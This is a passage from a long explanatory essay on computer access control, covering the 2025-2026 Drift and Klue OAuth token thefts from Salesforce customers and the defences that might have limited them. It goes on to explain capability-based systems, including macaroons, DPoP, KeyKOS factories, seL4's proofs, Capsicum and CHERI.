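There is less public evidence about how often the attackers used what they found. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers, but it was no longer valid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token, but suggests it could have come from another Drift customer's data. If so, the attackers were already using one victim's records to try to get into another company's account.

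Grubhub, a food delivery company, confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) cites reporting by BleepingComputer that the attackers had used data from the Drift thefts. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew that this was part of a pattern. Revoking Drift's tokens had cut off the original route, but other keys the attackers appeared to have stolen would keep working until each customer replaced them.

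Intruders had targeted support records before. Bradbury (2023) reported in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that an intruder had used a stolen credential to view files that Okta's customers uploaded with their support cases.

Google advised affected companies to search their own Salesforce data for credentials and replace any they found. Doing this before a breach would also help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an automated search can recognize a key with a standard format much more reliably than a password in the middle of a sentence. Cloudflare also can't replace a customer's password for another company's service, so it had to ask customers to do it.

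### Klue, June 2026

The same kind of theft happened in late 2025 at Gainsight, another supplier whose applications connect to Salesforce, and in 2026 at Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) summarizes an account by Huntress, a security company that used Klue. On 11 June the attackers got into Klue's systems with a credential that Klue had created for an experimental connection and never removed after abandoning the project. They then changed the code on Klue's servers to collect customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce and at least eight other services.

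FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, a warning from the body that oversees US stockbrokers, lists more than a dozen companies that confirmed they were affected. The stolen data again included support cases. The attackers emailed companies demanding that they get in touch, and named victims on a website for leaked data.

Neither FINRA nor Microsoft reports that the attackers at Klue also searched the support cases for credentials, so it isn't clear whether they did. Huntress said the data stolen from it contained no passwords, but that is little evidence about the other companies' data. Attackers therefore stole both tokens and support text again in 2026, but it remains unconfirmed whether they used the text to get into other systems. The Hacker News does report that attackers in the earlier phone-call campaign searched Salesforce data for credentials to other services.

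### Narrower scopes

Limiting Drift's scope would have prevented the most damaging part of the breach. If its token had allowed it to add contacts but not read support cases, the attackers would have had no case text to search. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, claims that Drift had far more access to Salesforce than a chatbot needs. That seems likely, although some customers may have wanted the chatbot to look up a visitor's earlier cases.

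Limited access reduced the harm in the Google Workspace part of the breach. The stolen email tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the attackers could not use them to read anyone else's mail at the same companies.

To limit each application's access, somebody has to find out what it needs, and the available scopes may not match those needs. An application can also inherit the access of the user who approves it, as happened in the phone-call attacks. The administrator then has to limit that user's account as well as the token. Cloudflare advises companies not to connect suppliers' applications through administrator accounts. If an application does not work with less access, the customer can only accept the broader access, persuade the supplier to change the application, or do without it.

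### Macaroons: tokens that a holder can weaken

To get a weaker version of an ordinary OAuth token, the holder generally has to ask the service that issued it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson et al., 2014) proposed a token, built on the cookies that websites use, that the holder can restrict without contacting anyone. Passing on a weaker version of one's own access is called attenuation.

The design relies on a keyed hash, a calculation that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short value, here called a signature. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation. Someone who sees only the message and its signature can't feasibly work out the key or produce the right signature for a different message.

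The issuer has a secret key *K* and gives each token an identifier. Writing *H*(key, message) for the keyed hash, the signatures are:

*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = *H*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, restriction *i*)

Each signature serves as the key for the next one. The token contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest signature.

Suppose Salesforce used macaroons and issued token 17 to a company that wanted to connect a chatbot. The company restricts the token to contacts before giving it to the chatbot's supplier. A visitor then asks the chatbot to correct her phone number, which is in contact record 4021. The supplier adds two more restrictions before passing the token to the small program that will make the change:

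| Who adds it | Restriction | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| **Salesforce** | none | *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, "token 17") |
| **The company** | contacts only | *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "contacts only") |
| **The supplier** | record 4021 only | *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "record 4021 only") |
| **The supplier** | until 12:05 today | *s*₃ = *H*(*s*₂, "until 12:05 today") |

The program sends Salesforce the identifier, the three restrictions and *s*₃. Salesforce has *K*, so it can calculate all four signatures in order and check that the last one matches *s*₃. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

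To remove the time limit, the program would have to send *s*₂, which it never received and can't work out from *s*₃. It would also need *s*₂ to change 12:05 to 18:00, because *s*₂ is the key for calculating the new signature. But it can add a fourth restriction, using *s*₃ as the key.

Macaroons also allow a restriction that only another service can satisfy. For instance, the company could require proof from its own login system that the person making the request still works there. The program would get this proof as a second macaroon and send both.

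Whether macaroons would have limited the Drift breach depends on which version of the token the attackers found. The supplier in the example has to keep the token with *s*₁ so that it can make new ones for later visitors. An intruder who stole that token could read every contact, and the restrictions the supplier adds to later tokens wouldn't prevent this. The company's own restriction would still protect the support cases. A narrow scope would give the same protection, but the company can add its restriction without waiting for the supplier to request less access.

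A service that receives a macaroon has to interpret every restriction in it and refuse the request if it can't. Any server that checks macaroons needs *K* or has to query a server that has it, and someone who stole *K* could issue unrestricted tokens. A macaroon is still a bearer token unless one of its restrictions ties it to a particular user or machine.

### Shorter lifetimes

Shorter lifetimes for access tokens would probably have made little difference. The attackers exported Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so even a token that expired after five minutes would have lasted long enough. They had also stolen Drift's refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens.

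Ending the whole connection sooner could have helped more. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but left its token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. If Zscaler had revoked the token in July, the attackers could not have used it in August.

For a company that still used Drift, the benefit of replacing credentials regularly would have depended on timing. Cloudflare now replaces the credentials of its connected applications every week, but only about four and a half days passed between the attackers' first login there and the export, so a weekly replacement might not have come in time. It would also have achieved nothing if the attackers could still get into Drift's systems and take the new credentials. Frequent replacement also creates work unless the company automates it, and a failed replacement can stop a connection that people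 rely on.

### Tokens that work only for one client

A service can also make a stolen token useless on its own by tying it to the application that received it. OAuth supports this through Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP. The application creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, and the service that issues the token links the token to the public one. With each request, the application sends a short message containing the request's time and address, signed with the private key. Someone who copies only the token can't sign these messages. Mutual TLS, an older method, ties the token to a certificate that the application uses when it connects.

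David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central problem in the Drift breach. Okta sells products that support DPoP, but he is right if the attackers could copy only the tokens. If Drift had kept the private keys with the tokens, the attackers could have copied both. Special hardware can prevent a private key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the application's server may still be able to make the hardware sign requests. The attackers at Klue changed the code on Klue's servers, so they might have been able to get requests signed this way.

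DPoP requires changes to both the application and the service it connects to, and the application's developers then have to protect and replace its keys. A customer can't use it unless both companies support it.

Okta itself relied on a simpler restriction, under which Drift's token worked only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta found in its logs that attackers had tried a stolen Drift token from an unapproved address and that Salesforce had refused it. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that the company's controls also protected it when Gainsight's tokens were later stolen.

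Bradbury said that setting up such a list takes days or weeks of testing and investigation. Many online services don't offer these restrictions at all. The supplier also has to connect from a predictable set of addresses and tell customers what they are, which both Drift and Gainsight did. The list has to be narrow too. One of the addresses used against Cloudflare belonged to Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran, so a rule that accepted any Amazon address would have let it through.

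Okta's experience is better evidence than a prediction about DPoP because the actual attack tested Okta's restriction. But Bradbury also said that the attackers were not persistent and seemed to be running a single script against many companies. An intruder who could send requests from Drift's own servers would have been using an approved address.

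## KeyKOS and seL4: operating systems built on capabilities

Anyone who copied one of Drift's tokens could use it, because the token was only text. An operating system can prevent this by keeping capabilities where programs can't read them. A program refers to a capability by number, and the kernel looks up what the number stands for. Unix does this for open files, using file descriptors, while KeyKOS and seL4 use capabilities throughout.

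### From Dennis and Van Horn to seL4

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) described a supervisor that gives each running computation a list of capabilities and lets it use only those. Several research systems of the 1970s followed this approach, including Hydra and Cambridge University's CAP. Tymshare, whose compiler overwrote the billing file, began developing KeyKOS in 1975 because its customers shared computers and didn't trust one another.

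KeyKOS was first used in production in January 1983, according to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues. It saved the state of every program, including its capabilities, every few minutes. At a trade show in 1990, the developers unplugged the computer on request, and the system was running again, with all its windows, within 30 seconds of the power returning. Saving capabilities matters more in a capability system than saving program state does in Unix, because a program that lost its capabilities in a restart would have no user account through which to regain access.

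Jonathan Shapiro, one of Bomberger's co-authors, later developed EROS, a research system that brought the KeyKOS design to PCs. Wikipedia's *SeL4* places seL4 in a different family, the L4 microkernels, which are small kernels that leave most of an operating system's work to ordinary programs. But like KeyKOS, seL4 lets a program act only on things for which the program holds a capability.

### How a program gets a reference

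KeyKOS calls its capabilities "keys". It keeps data in pages of 4,096 bytes and keys in nodes of 16 slots each. A program can read and write the bytes in its pages, but only the kernel can read the bits of a key. To use a key, the program specifies the slot that holds the key and the message for the kernel to send. A message can contain data and up to four keys.

A program that receives a message gets the keys in it and no other access from the sender. If the sender wants an answer, the kernel adds a key that lets the receiver reply once. Programs also need keys for storage and processor time, so a program may hold a key for three seconds of processor time and stop when they run out. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) lists things that a KeyKOS program doesn't get automatically, such as a terminal or its creator's files. Solitaire would therefore start without a window unless someone gave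 it a key to one.

Miller and colleagues call the general version of this rule the object-capability model. Suppose that Bob's program doesn't have a reference to Carol's calendar, which is itself a program that answers requests. There are four ways it could have one:

- **Introduction:** Alice's program has references to both Bob's program and the calendar, and sends Bob's program a copy of its reference to the calendar.
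- **Parenthood:** Bob's program creates the calendar.
- **Endowment:** Alice's program has a reference to the calendar and creates Bob's program with a copy of it.
- **Initial conditions:** Bob's program had the reference when the system started.

A program can pass a reference only to another program it can already reach, so two groups of programs with no connection between them can never gain one. Miller and colleagues summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The take-grant rules have much the same property, which makes them easy to analyse.

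### Lists and capabilities as two views of one table

*Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 paper by Miller and colleagues, answers three common claims about capabilities. One is that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists. Proponents of this claim argue that both store the same access matrix, access control lists by column and capabilities by row, so a program could convert either into the other without losing information. David Wagner, a security researcher, allowed the paper to say that he had once believed roughly this.

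The claim is correct for a table at one moment. Miller and colleagues reply that it ignores how programs make requests and how the table changes, and they describe three differences:

| | Access control lists | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Asking for a file** | a program gives a name, which carries no access | the reference that names the file also carries the access |
| **Who has a row** | usually a user account | each running program |
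| **Who can change access** | whoever may edit the file's list | each program, by passing on what it holds |

Tymshare lost its billing records because of this difference in how a program asks for a file. The difference arises because an access control list identifies who may use a file but doesn't give them a way to refer to it.

The other two differences depend more on practice. A list has to name everything it admits, and a list of running programs would be hard to keep up to date if they started and stopped every second, so administrators list accounts instead. But Lampson suggested in 1971 that rows could stand for processes, and Polaris later gave individual Windows programs their own accounts. A list-based system can therefore be more precise than most are, although it still needs names that are separate from permissions.

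### Boebert's attack

A more serious charge is that capabilities can't confine a program, meaning they can't stop it from passing data or access to outsiders. Paul Karger wrote in his 1988 Cambridge thesis that capability systems had a "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Earl Boebert had made the most influential argument for this in 1984, using the military rules for secret documents. Under those rules, people may read only at or below their clearance level and write only at or above it, so that secrets can't reach people with lower clearance.

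Suppose Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance, and each level has one area of memory. A service hands out exactly the capabilities that the rules allow. Alice can read and write the low area and write to the high one, while Bob can read and write the high area and read the low one. The attack takes four steps:

1. Alice stores her capability for writing to the low area in the low area itself.
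2. Bob reads the low area and takes the capability out.
3. Bob uses it to copy a secret from the high area into the low area.
4. Alice reads the secret.

The service made no mistake, and the system allowed every step. Li Gong took this as evidence that the right to use a capability always includes the right to give it away. Wallach and colleagues made a similar argument about Java in 1997. Programs that can exchange references can share access without the system checking, so one has to trust every program that receives a capability. If code can be downloaded from the internet, the number of such programs has no limit.

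Boebert's attack works only if an area that holds data can also hold capabilities. KeyKOS keeps them apart, and so do EROS and most other capability systems. The service can then give out separate permissions for each:

| | Low area | High area |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | read and write both data and capabilities | write data only |
| **Bob** | read data only | read and write both data and capabilities |

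Alice can still store her capability in the low area, but Bob can't take it out. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof by Shapiro and Weber (2000) that any capability system with these separate controls can enforce both confinement and the military rules. Boebert was right about the machine he described. His argument also applies to systems in which a capability is a string of bits, unless their designers add other protection. Drift's tokens were capabilities of that kind.

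This doesn't fully answer Wallach and colleagues, because their argument also covers programs that exchange references in the permitted way. Miller and colleagues reply that the programs must first be able to reach each other, which a system can prevent. But somebody has to make sure that an untrusted program starts with no route to the outside. KeyKOS had a mechanism for this, and Karger acknowledged in the same thesis that it achieved confinement.

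### Confining a program with a KeyKOS factory

Suppose a software firm sells a program that predicts which borrowers will stop repaying their loans. A bank wants to run it on its customers' records without revealing those records to the firm, which doesn't want the bank to copy its method. On most systems, one of them would have to trust the other.

KeyKOS solves this with a "factory", an object that creates copies of a program. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, in *Security in KeyKOS*, describe nearly the same situation. The exchange would go as follows:

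1. The firm puts its program in a factory, along with any keys the program needs, and seals the factory. Hardy (1986), in *Computer security system*, his patent on the idea, explains that sealing leaves the firm with no keys to the factory except one special type.
2. The firm gives the bank a key to the factory.
3. The bank passes this key to a factory of its own, which checks the keys that the firm's program would start with. A key that could let the program affect anything outside is a "hole", and the check fails if there is a hole the bank hasn't agreed to.
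4. If the check succeeds, the bank has the factory create the program in storage that the bank provides.
5. The bank gets a key for sending requests to the program, which doesn't let it read the program's code.

The program can now read the bank's records but can't send them to the firm, because it has no key that leads there. If the firm had included a key to its own supply of storage so that the program could save copies of the records there, the bank's factory would have found that key and would not have certified the program.

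This check lets the bank rule out a leak to the firm without reading the firm's code, because the code makes no difference if there is nowhere to send the records. Working out what Bob could change through Carol's program, by contrast, required reading that program's code. The bank does have to trust the factory mechanism and the kernel. Rajunas and colleagues count 25,000 lines of kernel code and another 25,000 outside the kernel that security depends on. The bank also has to be careful about which keys the program receives later, since the program could use a key to the network.

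Some keys are harmless enough to pass the check, but an ordinary read-only key is not always one of them. A program that can read a node may find another key there that allows writing, and use that key to change something further down. KeyKOS therefore has a "sense key", which weakens every key that a program fetches through it. This attenuation applies at every level, so a program that starts with a sense key can browse a whole structure of nodes and pages without being able to change any of it.

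Rajunas and colleagues admit that factories can't stop every leak. Suppose a confined program shares a read-only page with a program outside. The confined program can signal a 1 by reading the page, which brings it into memory, or a 0 by leaving it on disk. The outside program then reads the page and measures how long this takes. Other activity on the machine would make the signal unreliable. Rajunas and colleagues suggest that hiding the real clock from programs would close such channels.

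### Taking access back with a forwarder

Chander, Dean and Mitchell claimed in 2001 that revocation is "infeasible" when capabilities are unforgeable references. Once Bob's program holds a reference to Carol's calendar, that reference is all it needs to use the calendar, and nobody else can remove it, not even the calendar's creator. With an access control list, the owner can revoke Bob's access by deleting his entry.

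David Redell had described a solution in 1974. If Alice wants to let Bob use the calendar for a while, she doesn't give him her own reference. She creates two small linked objects, here called F and R. F passes every message to R, and R passes it to the calendar:

| Step | What happens | Who can use the calendar through F |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Alice creates F and R and gives R a reference to the calendar | nobody else yet |
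| **2** | Alice gives Bob a reference to F and keeps R for herself | Bob |
| **3** | Bob gives Ted a copy of his reference to F | Bob and Ted |
| **4** | Alice tells R to stop forwarding | nobody |

Bob and Ted still have their references to F, but F no longer leads anywhere. The critics are therefore right that nobody can take a capability away from its holder, but Alice can still end the access it gave, even without knowing that Ted exists. Long chains of forwarders could slow a system down, so KeyKOS and EROS store where a chain leads instead of following it every time.

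Alice has to plan for this in advance. If she had given Bob a direct reference, the only way to end his access would be to destroy the calendar. KeyKOS can do that thoroughly, because it cancels every key to an object when it reclaims the object's storage.

Rajunas and colleagues point out a second limitation. Suppose Bob requests an appointment from the calendar, and it returns a direct reference to that appointment. If R passes the reference on unchanged, Bob can keep using the appointment after Alice has shut R down. R could instead replace each such reference with another forwarder. Rajunas and colleagues advise against allowing any exchange of keys if Alice must be certain she can revoke access, although monitoring the exchange is sometimes enough. A forwarder also cannot recover information Bob has already copied.

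Miller and colleagues concede that the objections about confinement and revocation would both be correct if capabilities worked like physical keys, which people can copy and give to anyone. They argue that the comparison is misleading because in nearly every capability system built, a program can pass a reference only through another reference it holds. This argument defends the systems well, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of Boebert, who had stated which kind of machine he meant.

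### What the seL4 proofs establish

KeyKOS's guarantees depend on its kernel having no serious bugs. For seL4, researchers wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, and in 2009 they completed a proof that its C code does exactly that. A proof-checking program verified every step. For some processors they extended the proof to the machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

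seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, a page from the organization that oversees the kernel, lists three security properties that further proofs establish. Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorization. Availability means that it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. Confidentiality means that it can't learn information from other programs without authorization, and this is the property that matters most for confinement.

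NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where this work took place, calls its confidentiality result "intransitive noninterference". Noninterference means that nothing one program does can affect what another observes unless the policy allows information to pass between them. "Intransitive" means that the policy can require information to go through a particular program. For example, a secure phone's policy could let its message program send text to an encryption program, and let the encryption program send data to the radio, but allow no direct path from the message program to the radio. The proof then rules out a direct leak, but it doesn't guarantee that the encryption program encrypts the text.

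According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. The Foundation is reporting on its own project, but it also reports defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, which makes the claim more believable. The integrity proof rules out flaws in which the kernel itself lets a program write to memory that the program is only allowed to read. Copy Fail was a flaw of roughly this type in Linux. But seL4 leaves file management to an ordinary program running on top of it, and the kernel's proofs don't show that such a program is correct.

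The proofs also depend on assumptions, which seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- **Low-level code:** about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, are correct.
- **Hardware:** the processor works as the researchers' model of it predicts. The proofs don't apply if a component is faulty or a cosmic ray changes a value in memory.
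- **Devices:** nothing overwrites the kernel by a route that bypasses the processor. Many network cards can write directly to memory, so the software that controls such a card needs verification too.
- **Timing:** confidentiality covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data, but not information that a program could infer by measuring how long something takes.

Timing channels like those Rajunas and colleagues described therefore remain outside the proofs. The researchers have built mechanisms to block them, but in the September talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) still listed verifying the newest of these as a next step. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proofs, reports that verification of a version for several processor cores is also unfinished. This means a product may use seL4 in a configuration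 that nobody has verified.

Even a perfectly verified kernel enforces whatever distribution of capabilities it is given. Suppose a car maker runs the brakes and the music player on one seL4 machine, and accidentally gives the music player a capability to write to the brake program's memory. The music player can then overwrite the brake program without violating any theorem about the kernel. The integrity theorem applies only if programs meant to be isolated have no write access to each other.

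seL4's developers have reduced the room for such mistakes. An engineer can write down which program should hold which capabilities in a language called capDL, and a verified program sets up the machine to match. The engineer no longer has to trust the setup, but the description itself can still be wrong. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that using a verified kernel doesn't make a system isolated unless its design and initial setup are right too. The abstract of a keynote in seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) adds that a system can be unpredictable as a whole even if each part behaves exactly as proven.

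### Granting access by choosing a file

A car's designer can decide in advance which capabilities each program needs, but on a desktop those needs depend on what the user does next. CapDesk, an experimental desktop that Miller and colleagues describe, treats the user's choice of a file as permission for a program to use that file, as Polaris did for existing Windows programs. Its developers wrote it in E, a programming language that follows the object-capability rule.

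The file dialog belongs to CapDesk, not to the program that needs the file. CapDesk has access to all of the user's files, so it can display them and give the program a reference to the chosen one. Double-clicking a file or dragging it onto a program works the same way. Similarly, when someone uploads a photograph through a web browser, the website receives the photograph but not the folder it came from.

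A program written for CapDesk can also divide its access among its parts. An email program could give its address book to one part and its network connection to another, and give an encryption library neither. A malicious library then couldn't send itself to everyone in the address book. CapDesk's developers used this principle to build DarpaBrowser, a web browser that could use a potentially malicious component to display pages.

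Polaris could limit a program as a whole but not its parts. Every part of Excel had the same access, so a harmful macro in a spreadsheet the user opened could damage that spreadsheet, but not the user's other documents.

There is little evidence about how well either system worked for real users. Miller and colleagues report that Polaris users regularly left macros on because they were no longer afraid of their documents, which suggests the limits didn't get in their way. But Miller and colleagues don't say how many people used Polaris or whether it ever stopped an attack, and they don't compare it with ordinary Windows. Outside reviewers examined the security of DarpaBrowser, which Miller and colleagues describe as a proof of concept and not yet a practical browser.

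Both systems also had gaps. CapDesk had all of the user's access, so a serious bug in it would expose everything the user could access. Any program the user started outside CapDesk ran without its limits. A file dialog can't protect a user whom an attacker has persuaded to choose the wrong file.

### Why desktops and servers rarely use them

Most existing programs rely on ambient authority. They open files by name, read shared settings and start other programs, and they fail if the system refuses. KeyKOS supported these programs unchanged by running an entire Unix system on top of its kernel. This isolated copies of Unix from one another, but within each copy Solitaire could still delete all of its user's files.

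To get the full benefit, developers have to rewrite programs to accept references instead of names. Miller and colleagues point out that old and new programs can run side by side, so developers can do this gradually. But the first developer to rewrite a program gains little while most other programs on the machine still have all of the user's access.

Capability systems also make it hard to list everyone who can reach a resource. Instead of reading an access control list, an auditor has to search everything that every program holds. Military rules required records of who had access to what. Rajunas and colleagues planned a database that would record every connection in KeyKOS and when it changed, but in 1986 they had only a prototype.

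An access control list quickly shows an auditor who has direct permission, which is often all the auditor needs to know. Defenders of capabilities can point out that the list leaves out indirect access, such as Bob's route to a file through Carol's program, but finding indirect access requires analysing connections in either kind of system.

References can also spread further than anyone intended. Bob can pass a direct reference to anyone he can reach, and they can pass it on. Access control lists don't prevent leaks either, since Bob can fetch a file for people who aren't on its list. But those people depend on Bob and lose access when the owner removes him from the list, while someone who receives a direct reference can keep using it after Bob has gone. A forwarder solves this if the grantor set one up, and confinement solves it if Bob's program can't reach outsiders. Neither helps once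 a direct reference is circulating among programs that can communicate freely.

The main obstacle is probably that existing software relies on ambient authority. An organization could build better audit tools for a new system, or require forwarders, but it couldn't rewrite all the software its staff use. seL4's success in specialized devices fits this explanation, because a manufacturer chooses or writes most of the software in such a device. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the other two problems are also smaller there. If the capabilities stay fixed, the capDL description shows who holds what, and an engineer can see where references might spread.

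### Where they run in 2025 and 2026

Heiser (2026) reports in *IEEE Reliability Magazine* that seL4 runs in systems where security or safety is critical. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* gives examples from cars, aerospace, infrastructure, defence and secure communications, including the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The Foundation adds that many other uses are not public, so outsiders cannot easily count them.

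The clearest consumer example is the Chinese car maker NIO. Its 2024 slides describe the L60, a car from its ONVO brand, as having an seL4-based system. The slides also give a figure of more than 600,000 vehicles for SkyOS, NIO's family of operating systems, but only two of the four SkyOS variants shown in NIO's 2023 slides use seL4. Most of the 600,000 cars probably had neither of those two, since the 2024 slides show other variants in production from 2022 and the full family only from the third quarter of 2024. By September 2025 SkyOS was in use across all three of NIO's brands, according to ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025), which gives no figure for how many of those cars use seL4.

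The NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, has also built products and systems on seL4 in recent years. One of its researchers was due to speak about them at the seL4 Summit (2026) on 1 September.

Sculpt OS is a general-purpose operating system from the Genode project, whose programs also use capabilities to reach one another. Phoronix's *Sculpt OS 26.10 Released* reports that the October 2026 version is the first to run on Genode's own microkernel instead of one from another project. The new version also updates VirtualBox, which lets users run Windows or Linux in a virtual machine. Sculpt can limit what the virtual machine reaches, but the programs inside it have the same ambient authority as on any other computer.

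## Capsicum and CHERI: capabilities added to existing software

Capsicum adds capabilities to the operating system, and CHERI adds them to the processor. Both build on systems people already use, so developers can convert one program at a time.

### Capsicum's capability mode

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added a "capability mode" to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. A program starts with all of its user's access and opens the files and connections it needs. It then makes a system call to enter capability mode. After that, it can't open a file by its path, contact a network address or refer to another running program by its process ID. It can use only the file descriptors it already holds and any that other programs send it. Any program it starts is also in capability mode, and neither program can leave that mode.

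Unix was designed to protect users from one another, but *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (Anderson, 2017) points out that people now often want finer control, such as the ability to share a single contact or calendar.

A program that opened a file only for reading may still be able to use its ordinary file descriptor to change who else can read the file. Capsicum therefore lets a program wrap a descriptor in a capability that allows only the operations the program chooses from a list of about 60. The program can derive weaker capabilities from this one, but not stronger ones. Unlike a Linux capability, a Capsicum capability refers to a particular file or connection.

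A capability can also refer to a directory, and its holder can open anything beneath that directory. A web server could give each of its worker programs the directory of one website. The kernel refuses any path containing "..", which means "go up one level", even if the path would stay inside the directory. Watson and colleagues chose this rule because two cooperating programs might otherwise rearrange the directories during the check and reach files outside the one they were given.

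### Converting four programs

Watson and colleagues converted three FreeBSD utilities and Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based:

| Program | What it does | Lines added or changed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **tcpdump** | displays network traffic | 2, or about 10 with further limits | too small to measure |
| **dhclient** | obtains a network address | 2 | too small to measure |
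| **gzip** | compresses files | 409 (about 16% more code) | 2.4 milliseconds per run |
| **Chromium** | displays web pages | about 100 | none reported |

tcpdump was easy because it opens everything it needs at the start and then spends its time interpreting packets. The second part is the dangerous one, since strangers can write the packets. Two lines between the parts put the program in capability mode. But it could still read what the user typed at the terminal, which took a few more lines to prevent. It also lost the ability to look up the names of computers. The library code for this opened a settings file only when it was first needed, and by then the program was in capability mode. Watson and colleagues fixed this by sending the lookups to a separate service on the same machine.

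dhclient was already in two parts, one of which kept root's access. The two new lines restricted the other part much more tightly, but it could still write whatever it liked to the system log and change the program's record of network addresses.

gzip needed more work because nobody had divided it before. In the new version, one part opens the files and passes them to a second part, which compresses them in capability mode. At first the new version ran faster than the original, which made no sense. Watson and colleagues found that they had forgotten to pass on the user's chosen compression level, so the second part was using the wrong method. The compiler couldn't detect the mistake, because both parts had a correctly defined variable for the level. Once they had corrected this, starting the second part took 2.4 milliseconds whatever the size of the file. For files of around half a megabyte,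 the two versions were within 5% of each other.

Chromium needed only 100 lines of code to use Capsicum because Google had already separated the code that displays pages from the rest of the browser. The Windows version used more than 22,000 lines to restrict that code, and the code could still contact any server on the internet. A Linux version needed 200 lines of policy, but the policy allowed broad access because precise rules were hard to write. Capsicum's own developers made this comparison, which describes the browser as it was in 2010.

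### CHERI: pointers with limits

Using Capsicum with gzip required splitting gzip into two running programs, because all the code in a running program shares the same memory. CHERI, a design from SRI International and the University of Cambridge, can set limits inside a single running program.

CHERI changes pointers, the values that programs use to refer to places in memory. In C and C++, a pointer on an ordinary processor is just a number. If a program has a pointer to an area of 1,000 bytes and a bug makes it read the byte after the last one, the program gets whatever is stored there. Attackers use such bugs to read secrets or take over the program.

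CHERI replaces the number with a capability that the processor checks each time the program uses it. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) describes the version for 64-bit processors, in which a pointer grows to 128 bits plus a one-bit tag. The 128 bits hold the address, the bounds of the area the program may use, and permissions, such as reading or writing. The tag shows whether the capability is valid. Software can't turn the tag on, and overwriting any part of the capability with ordinary data turns it off.

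A CHERI program can make a new capability only from one it already holds, and the new one can't have wider bounds or more permissions. In the simplest design Saltzer and Schroeder described, the processor checked every access against a single start and length, which only the supervisor could set. With CHERI, each pointer has its own limits, and any program can tighten them without asking the kernel.

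### A picture for an untrusted library

Suppose a photo program uses someone else's library to decode pictures. A compressed picture occupies bytes 5,000 to 5,999 of the program's memory, and a password begins at byte 6,000. The program holds a capability that covers both. From that capability it makes a read-only one for the picture. It also makes a write-only capability for an empty area, bytes 8,000 to 11,999, where the library should put the decoded picture. It passes only these two capabilities to the library.

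The picture turns out to be malicious and takes control of the library through a bug. On an ordinary processor, the library could now read or change anything in the program's memory. With CHERI, it can do much less:

| What the library tries | Result |
|---|---|
| **Read byte 5,200** | works |
| **Read byte 6,000, where the password starts** | refused, because it is out of bounds |
| **Write to byte 5,200** | refused, because the capability is read-only |
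| **Extend the bounds to byte 6,999** | gives no valid capability |
| **Use the number 6,000 as a pointer** | refused, because it has no valid tag |
| **Write nonsense to bytes 8,000 to 11,999** | works |

The program has to make sure that no other capability reaches the library, including any left in the processor's temporary storage from earlier work. It also has to guard against later misuse of the capability it did pass. If it finishes with the picture and reuses bytes 5,000 to 5,999 for a new password, a library that kept its capability can read the password, because the bounds and tag are still valid. *A Formal CHERI-C Semantics for Verification* (2022) notes that CHERI's basic checks don't catch this kind of error, called use after free. A system can add revocation, which finds capabilities for memory no longer in use and invalidates them before anyone reuses it. KeyKOS did something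 similar when it reclaimed an object's storage.

The processor also can't check whether the bounds are sensible. Programs usually get memory from an allocator, software that hands it out in blocks. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) found that some allocators undermine the protection a programmer might expect from CHERI.

### How much it stops and what it costs

*A Formal CHERI-C Semantics for Verification* cites a study that attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to errors in the use of memory. CHERI's pointers are meant to address these errors, but CHERI wouldn't stop all of them, since the 70% includes errors like use after free. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge, which develops CHERI, claims that it prevents or limits the impact of "a significant majority" of software vulnerabilities. That majority includes flaws that attackers can still exploit, but with less effect. Even a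 flaw that CHERI stops may let an attacker crash the program, because a forbidden access normally ends the program.

How much CHERI slows a program depends heavily on the program. CHERI doubles the size of a pointer, so fewer pointers fit in the cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* measured the slowdown on Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor. It was significant for small sets of data and shrank for sets too large for the cache. Copying data was not noticeably slower. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* concluded in 2023 that CHERI's effect on software speed was still difficult to reason about, so a single percentage would probably be misleading.

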